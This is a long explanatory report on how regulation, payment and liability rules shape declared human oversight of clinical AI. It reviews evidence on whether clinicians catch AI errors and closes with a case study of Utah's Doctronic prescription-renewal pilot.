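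None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering both independence and consequences, but asks the FDA to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the grid. If the agency agrees, the exemption will become more valuable, because developers who qualify for it will also avoid the grid.

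Supervised products do seem to be making progress under the existing rules. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. (This conflicts with The Medical Futurist's statement that no authorised device uses a large language model. Innolitics adds that a fixed protocol sits behind UpDoc's conversation, which may explain the difference.)

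### Payment

The AMA's categories can create the opposite incentive. Medicare's fee for many CPT codes includes an amount for the physician's work and another for staff, equipment and other expenses. Code 92229 covers automated analysis of retinal photographs at the point of care. Medicare pays nothing for physician work under this code, because no physician reads the images, but the office can still charge for the test.

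Without autonomous software, a family doctor would have to send eye photographs to someone qualified to read them, who could then bill for the reading. The autonomous category therefore helps the developer sell to offices that have no eye specialist, which have less use for an assistive product. A radiologist who uses assistive software normally bills the usual fee for reading the scan. The software often brings no separate payment, so the hospital has to recover the software's cost by saving time or improving care.

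This incentive has limits. A CPT code doesn't oblige an insurer to pay, and many newer AI services have only temporary codes, for which Medicare usually sets no national price. The panel that edits the codes reviews applications, so developers can't choose their own category. But where an insurer does pay for software to replace a specialist's reading, the developer gains from showing that no specialist is involved.

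### Liability and signatures

American courts usually judge a malpractice claim by whether the clinician was as careful as a competent colleague would have been. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted report has adopted its contents and will find it hard to blame the software for an error that a careful reading would have caught. The signature doesn't automatically protect the developer from a claim that the product was defective or came with poor warnings, but the developer can argue that its instructions told a trained professional to check the draft.

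Makers of drugs and medical devices already use a similar argument. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, they can often meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the physician. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so it isn't clear how far the doctrine would protect a software developer. Even so, developers probably have an incentive to declare that the clinician decides.

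Hospitals have more mixed incentives. They are usually liable for the negligence of the clinicians they employ, so moving responsibility from the software to a staff doctor may not save them any money. If a hospital's policy states that a radiologist checks every report, but the hospital doesn't have the staff to do this, a patient's lawyer could use the policy against it. A hospital might be better off declaring only as much oversight as it can provide.

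Clinicians often want developers to take more responsibility for clinical AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is a request to a regulator, not a statement of current malpractice law. Some developers of autonomous AI, such as Abramoff and colleagues, have supported the principle that its creator should assume liability. Under this principle, they would take on liability by declaring a system autonomous, but might not if they declared a human in the loop.

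State law can determine which level a practice declares. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A therapy practice that declared its treatment-planning software autonomous would be admitting to breaking the law, so every lawful practice should report human approval. But a practice where the therapist approves plans without reading them would report human approval too. States can also loosen such rules, as Utah has done with waivers for AI prescription renewals.

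### Device classes in Europe

European law treats decision support very differently. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software above Class I cannot go on sale without the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices.

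A developer can't avoid these classes by saying that a doctor makes the decision, because the rule also covers software that only informs the doctor. The software that names one antibiotic could avoid FDA enforcement in the United States but would need outside assessment in Europe. Developers have much less reason to overstate human involvement under the European rule.

MDCG 2019-11, the official European guidance on classifying medical software, bases a device's class partly on how much the software contributes to the clinical decision. For a patient in a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is in Class III, but software that only informs clinical management is in Class IIa. A developer of stroke software could therefore save a lot of work by describing its output as one piece of information among several.

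The previous law, the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, is a useful precedent for letting developers rate themselves. It had no special rule for decision-support software, and much of that software fell into Class I by default. For an ordinary Class I product, the manufacturer declared that the product met the requirements, and no notified body checked. The MDR replaced the directive in May 2021 and moved most of this software into higher classes. Some older products can stay on the market under transitional rules until the end of 2028, if they meet certain conditions and don't change significantly.

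At least some of those Class I declarations were correct, because the old rules put a great deal of software in the lowest class. Manufacturers still work out the class themselves under the MDR, but a higher class now brings in an outside assessor, who can disagree with their classification.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that medical software is normally high-risk if the MDR requires a third party to assess it. A developer who declares a human in the loop therefore avoids these duties only if the declaration also lowers the device class enough to avoid outside assessment, which Rule 11 makes difficult.

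Article 14 requires the developer to ensure that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. A developer who declares low autonomy because a clinician reviews every output must still give that clinician a realistic way to do so. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a human on the loop may be enough for some systems. A developer would find it much harder to justify having nobody able to intervene.

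Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This makes declared oversight expensive. A hospital that says night-shift doctors supervise its brain-scan software, for example, would have to train them to recognise the software's mistakes and let them overrule it, not just put their names on a rota. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, report that fines for breaking high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite a European survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

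Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline, but the EU has since postponed it. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the separate uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by product laws such as the MDR. The duties for medical devices could also change before then, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit some of them where the product law already gives equivalent protection.

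Annex III gives developers a more direct incentive to claim that a system has little influence. A developer can conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the decision and only performs, for example, a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's health. Software that ranks individual patients by urgency would therefore probably not qualify, even if its developer said that a dispatcher made the final decision.

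### When human involvement is only formal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision about cancer treatment would surely have such an effect. The GDPR allows these automated decisions only in limited circumstances. The limits are tighter for decisions that use health data, which generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

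Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a doctor's review keeps a decision from being "solely" automated only if the oversight is meaningful. A token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score, and a bank then decided whether to lend. A poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

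The retinal camera has a similar arrangement. If the family doctor almost always follows the software's answer, a patient could argue that the software made the decision. A court might not extend a ruling about credit to medicine, where doctors have professional duties and often know more about the patient. Still, a developer or hospital would be unwise to rely only on the fact that the person using the software is a doctor.

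Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a reason to declare human involvement but little protection if the involvement isn't real, so how often clinicians defer to software matters legally as well as medically. The FDA's exemption is easier to satisfy on paper because it depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the software's advice.

### Incentives are not proof of misreporting

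The same rules can give two American developers opposite incentives. The developer of the antibiotic software has a strong reason to emphasise the doctor's judgement, because this could keep the product out of device regulation. The developer of the retinal camera can't use that exemption because its software analyses images, and the product would lose its main selling point if an eye specialist had to read every photograph. If either developer exaggerated, the first would probably overstate the human's role and the second would probably overstate the software's independence, so it isn't safe to assume that developers always play down autonomy.

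The legal rules and the lawyers' advice establish a motive to exaggerate, but they don't show that anyone has done so. To prove misreporting, an investigator would have to show that the declared checks didn't exist or couldn't work. To prove it was deliberate, the investigator would also have to show that the developer or hospital knew this. A wrong level can also result from an ambiguous scale, an old software version or a hospital that uses the product in an unexpected way.

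Developers can reasonably reply that they chose a low level because they designed the product cautiously. Two products that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, lend this some support. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes both as producing preliminary text for a physician to review. Both analyse images, so their developers couldn't have expected physician review to exempt them from device regulation. The developers may have wanted to reduce the evidence they would need or their exposure to lawsuits, but they may also have thought that a radiologist should check the draft.

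Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, also treat greater autonomy as optional. They propose five levels, A0 to A4, and argue that it may remain appropriate for software only to advise (A1) or to prepare an action for a clinician to approve (A2). On this view, a developer may stay at A2 without hiding a more autonomous product or waiting for permission to release one.

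The reply is more convincing when the design enforces the label. At A2, a clinician must give explicit, informed approval in each case before the software can release an order. A developer can show that no order goes out without a click, but it is much harder to show that the approval was informed, because a doctor clicks the same button whether or not they studied the patient's record.

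## What clinicians do when they are meant to check

Requiring a clinician to approve the software's output protects a patient from an error only if five things happen. The clinician must see the output, have the time and information to judge it, notice the error, decide that the software is wrong, and get the result changed before it does harm. If each of these happened nine times in ten, independently of the others, clinicians would correct only about 59% of errors.

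Automation bias mainly affects whether clinicians notice the AI's errors and disagree with it. A hospital could eliminate this bias and still have weak review, because some errors never reach a reviewer and some corrections come too late.

### Seeing the output

Clinicians can't review a sepsis alert that never goes off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when independent testing found that its area under the curve was only 0.63, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use hadn't revealed that its risk estimates had become less reliable. This isn't surprising, since each doctor sees few patients and can't easily compare thousands of predictions with outcomes.

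Price (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors in medical AI often go unnoticed. Price adds that some problems, such as worse performance in one group of patients, fall outside the regular reporting systems.

Clinicians can also ignore an output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 staff at a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. An unused draft can't mislead a patient, but it doesn't show that somebody caught an error.

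### Time and information

Reviewing an AI's output takes much longer than approving it. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half each day editing notes.

AI can also make reviewers faster but more likely to miss disease. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the mean time for a double reading of a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13 when radiologists had AI support. Their specificity rose by 28%, so they flagged fewer healthy women, but their sensitivity fell by 7%, so they missed more cancers. The images included far more cancers than ordinary screening would, and timing stopped once the radiologist had flagged or cleared the examination. In an earlier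 study, readings took longer with AI, at 72 seconds compared with 63 without it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found no sign that clinicians defer to software more often when they are hurried. Pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's incorrect one. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although the experts' estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. These are descriptive figures from a reduced data set, so they are only suggestive.

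The 7% also overstates the experts' resistance, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or agreed with them. The AI led them to cross the 25% threshold only 67 times, and more than half of those changes were for the worse.

More time wouldn't help clinicians catch a mistake if the evidence of it isn't on the screen. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor checking one X-ray at a time would have had little chance of discovering this.

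### Noticing the error

Biro and colleagues tested in 2025 whether doctors notice mistakes in AI-drafted messages. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
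- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of them, and the ketoacidosis by 15. Only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

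The two-thirds miss rate may not apply generally, because the experiment was small and doctors may be less careful when no real patient is waiting for the reply. But more than one draft in five was seriously wrong, which should have made the doctors more suspicious than a good product would. Biro and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors using a more reliable product could see fewer errors but miss a larger share of them.

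The clot and the ketoacidosis were also errors of omission. *For the record* notes that these errors are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A draft about stomach viruses can be accurate in every sentence and still endanger that child because it doesn't mention ketoacidosis.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. A preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

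Doctors with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed set. Since only half of the flawed set contained errors, the drop in scores on those cases was probably larger than the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. It does show that trained doctors with more than 12 minutes per case often failed to filter out the errors.

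Experience helps more consistently than the trial in Pakistan might suggest, but not always enough. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne studied how radiologists read mammograms when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell sharply. According to RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment, even highly experienced radiologists did worse, though their accuracy fell less than that of their junior colleagues.

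*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a clearer difference. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, and the AI sometimes flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these features as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false flags. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, one or two unusually careful specialists could explain the last result.

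### Disagreeing with the software

A clinician may abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded when this happened. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

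Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, so they clearly benefited overall.

But physicians were less likely to resist CORA's mistakes when a citation seemed to support CORA. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Apparent support also made them more likely to adopt correct advice, which they did in 76.9% of cases with it and 34% without it.

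The researchers didn't randomly assign better or worse citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, although the instructions told them to judge the two separately. Still, the result raises a concern about rules that rely on clinicians reviewing the basis for a recommendation, such as the FDA's exemption for decision support, because sources that help physicians accept good advice can also make bad advice look well founded.

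Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

Disagreeing with an AI tool can also mean more work and legal risk for the clinician than agreeing with it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagines a tool that flags probable cancer on a thyroid ultrasound where the specialist sees a harmless cyst. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. A cautious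 doctor could reasonably order the biopsy without believing the AI, so the wrong output would take effect even without automation bias.

Warning clinicians about an AI's reliability may help them disagree with it. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

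However, three other AI models produced the traffic light, so AI did part of the checking, and the light could show green if all three made the same mistake. Hospitals should also only use recommendations that are wrong far less than half the time. The light would then nearly always be green, and physicians might pay less attention to it.

### Getting the result changed

A correction has to arrive before doctors act on the draft. In the earlier example of the emergency department without a radiologist at night, it comes the next morning, hours after they may have done so.

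Edits are also a poor sign that anyone has corrected an error. In the simulation with patient messages, between 35% and 45% of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 65% missed the error. At least four of the 20 doctors must therefore have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded those reviews as active oversight.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and had to edit almost all of those they used. Some of the edits may only have shortened the text, since the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and staff at the New York health system preferred concise ones. The high rate of editing may therefore overstate how thoroughly clinicians checked the drafts.

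It is also uncertain how much time these drafts save. Replies at the New York health system went out 6.76% faster with AI drafts, although staff took slightly more steps to send them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors at a rural health system. Its main concern is that AI mistakes can take up doctors' time. If correcting drafts takes as long as writing replies, clinicians will be strongly tempted to correct less.

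### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer has to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and routine use of AI might erode that knowledge. A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using AI routinely. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

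The researchers stressed the limits of their observational study, according to Scimex. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other factors may have changed over the same period, such as patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

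| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

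The Norwegian results suggest that a loss of skill as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely among these 13 doctors, though a smaller loss could fit both studies. In the Polish study, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. The Norwegian confidence intervals went no lower than 0.79 for the inexperienced doctors and 0.76 for the experienced ones, although the two studies counted different growths. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third colonoscopy study, presents that study's findings as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI. It is too early for hospitals to assume that doctors are losing skill, but reasonable to watch for it.

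### Where review worked

Human review can remove most errors. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look odd on the page, so they may be easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis written in fluent prose.

Specialists have also successfully combined their own judgement with AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed samples with and without AI. In 477 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (9.1%), they correctly diagnosed a sample they had got wrong unaided, and the reverse was less common.

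The largest success is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez describes in detail. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer and had no group in which AI worked alone.

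Radiologists' strong performance in MASAI is compatible with their poor performance in Dratsch's experiment. Dratsch and colleagues examined what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI averaged over all the women screened, and the AI's advice was presumably right for most of them. A clinician can therefore be more accurate with AI than without it and still miss most of the AI's mistakes. Developers often cite average accuracy in support of human oversight, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the human catches.

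A real-world trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that a classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

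### AI alone, the clinician alone, and both

Some people argue that human review makes care worse. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a JAMA article whose authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians using AI. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that medicine also requires human judgement and intuition. In a survey covered in the same report, no physician wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions independently. This is strong evidence of what physicians would accept, but it doesn't show whether they are more accurate than AI.

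Several trials are relevant to accuracy. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial gave 50 physicians an hour each to work through up to six written cases. *AI Consilium* cites two later trials, one on patient management (Goh and colleagues, 2025) and one on diagnosis (Everett and colleagues, 2026).

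| Trial | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Patient management, 2025 | Lower | Higher, but slower | Not clearly worse than clinician with AI |
| Diagnosis, 2026 | Lower | Higher | Not clearly worse than clinician with AI |
| Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The gap between 76% and 92% in the 2024 trial is weaker evidence against human review than it appears. The physicians were making their own diagnoses with a chatbot available, not checking a finished one, and some may have asked it few questions or used it badly. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory.

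Chanda's experiment is closer to a real review, because every physician saw CORA's answer before deciding. The last figure in the table follows from the published counts, which imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. Giving physicians the final say lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with CORA alone. They kept 31 correct answers where CORA was wrong, but did not adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 cases where their own was wrong. Most of the loss came from physicians trusting CORA too little, so a campaign against automation bias could have made them less accurate.

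This doesn't show that a hospital could safely remove the physician, because the questions were multiple-choice and came from existing benchmarks. When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA on open-ended questions from newer case reports, the version using a Llama 4 model got only 62.2% right. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but open-ended questions are closer to practice, where clinicians aren't given a list of possible answers. The written cases also presented facts that someone had already gathered, and gathering them is often the hardest part of a diagnosis.

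AI alone may still come out further ahead in these comparisons, since GPT-4 is now an old model. The trials already give good reason to reject the assumption that adding a clinician always makes a system more accurate, but they don't establish which of the remaining errors would hurt patients most. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still be worthwhile if they prevent a few fatal mistakes, but a hospital would have to show that they do.

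### Planning for a weak reviewer

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that policymakers should rely less on clinicians as a safeguard. Regulators and accreditation bodies can check a product centrally, and hospitals can test it locally, but they leave much of the remaining work to the clinician treating the patient. Price thinks clinicians are poorly prepared for this because they often lack the time and don't know enough about AI, and because they come to defer to a machine that is usually right.

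Often no clinician qualified to check the tool is available. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers. Such a tool is of little use to clinics without an ophthalmologist, where patients might benefit from it most.

Price expects clinicians to stay in the loop for a long time in many settings, and doesn't want to remove them everywhere. Where they stay, hospitals should tell them exactly what their job is, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from verifying it, and a doctor who is good at one may have no time for the other. Hospitals should also train them and monitor how well the clinician and the AI perform together.

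In the longer term, Price wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, in settings with limited medical expertise. Price also wants the FDA to require evidence about how people will actually use it. Once a product is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its output.

Sánchez cites a precedent for such testing, a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, with no specialist rereading the images at the point of care. The system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A clinic with no eye doctor can use these figures directly, but it would learn very little from a trial in which specialists corrected the software.

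The proposal is harder to apply to a language model that answers almost any medical question, because no trial could cover everything it might be asked. Testing at a few hospitals can also give false reassurance, as the pneumonia algorithm shows. The small hospitals that most need help often lack the staff to run their own audits. These are good reasons to keep a reviewer for many uses, but not to assume that the reviewer is effective. A developer can keep a human in the loop and still prove that the product is acceptably safe when that human is tired or inexperienced.

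A declared "human in the loop" establishes that somebody has a duty to review each output, but not how often that person catches errors. The doctors who missed most of the faulty messages would have had the same label as the dermatology physicians who usually resisted CORA's mistakes when its citations looked weak.

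## A test case: AI prescription renewals in Utah

People in Utah can renew some prescriptions through a chatbot instead of contacting a doctor. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs the service and charges $4 per renewal. For about the first seven months, a physician had to approve every renewal, even though news reports described the service as AI that worked without doctors when it became public in January 2026. Patients therefore got more human checking than the reports suggested, whereas the usual worry about oversight levels is that a hospital promises a human check that patients don't really get.

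The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah could allow the experiment because it has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company while the company tests a product. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, negotiates the terms.

### What the agreement requires

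Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract signed in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's software authorise renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The contract lists about 190 permitted drugs, for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

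The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks patients' prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, whether the patient has side effects or allergies, what else they take, and whether they have had the laboratory tests the drug requires. If everything fits the guidelines, the software approves the renewal. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician, for instance when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can query any renewal the AI approved.

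The amount of physician review falls in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Position of the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | On the loop |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases | Out of the loop for most renewals |

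Patients lose the most protection in the move from phase one to phase two, even though physicians still review every case. A physician can stop a dangerous renewal in phase one, but in phase two the patient may already be taking the drug when the physician notices the problem. The contract sets no deadline for the phase-two review.

Sources disagree about what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on a Politico report, describes it as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar rule. But the contract refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", so the threshold counts patients, not prescriptions, and applies to the whole pilot. The contract is the better authority, although the state can amend the plan in writing and may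 have done so without announcing it.

The difference matters for safety because, under the overall rule, Doctronic could complete phase one mostly with blood pressure tablets and then renew blood thinners after its physicians had checked few of those prescriptions. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so a rule for each class would require physicians to check up to 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

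The sources have a smaller disagreement about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the contract requires physicians to review all of them. If Fierce Healthcare is right, the state has agreed to much less checking than it originally required.

The contract also doesn't specify how well the software must perform before it can move to the next phase. Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't have to reach a particular rate.

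### Autonomous in the headlines

Becker's wrote in January that the AI would renew prescriptions "without physician involvement", although the same article mentioned the 250 reviews. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* described renewals "without human oversight". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) said that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* said that the system renews prescriptions "autonomously", then reported what the reviewing physicians thought of its recommendations.

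All four descriptions fit phase three much better than phase one. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) more accurately reported that humans would oversee the early refills and that the system would eventually work autonomously.

The state and the company described the software more carefully than most headlines did. The contract describes it as working "with physician review". In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the sandbox law promised "doctor, not device". Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". If the declared level is what the developer and the state said, it was roughly right for phase one, though most people would have heard the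 journalists' version.

The journalists' mistake is understandable, because the contract legally permits the software to authorise renewals from the start and separately requires physicians' approval as a safety measure. Doctronic also meant the approval requirement to be temporary. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

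A doctor can be named on a prescription without having checked it. Under the contract, the state won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, most prescriptions could therefore name a doctor who had never seen the case. An investigator who only counted names would miss any drop in oversight since phase one.

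In its terms of service, Doctronic described the AI's role differently again. It denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and claimed that it couldn't be liable for malpractice, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state replied that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. It proposed removing the malpractice clause entirely and removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals. Doctronic had told the state that its software would perform a function physicians currently perform, so it is hard to see why it should have told patients otherwise.

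### What the physicians thought

In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests.

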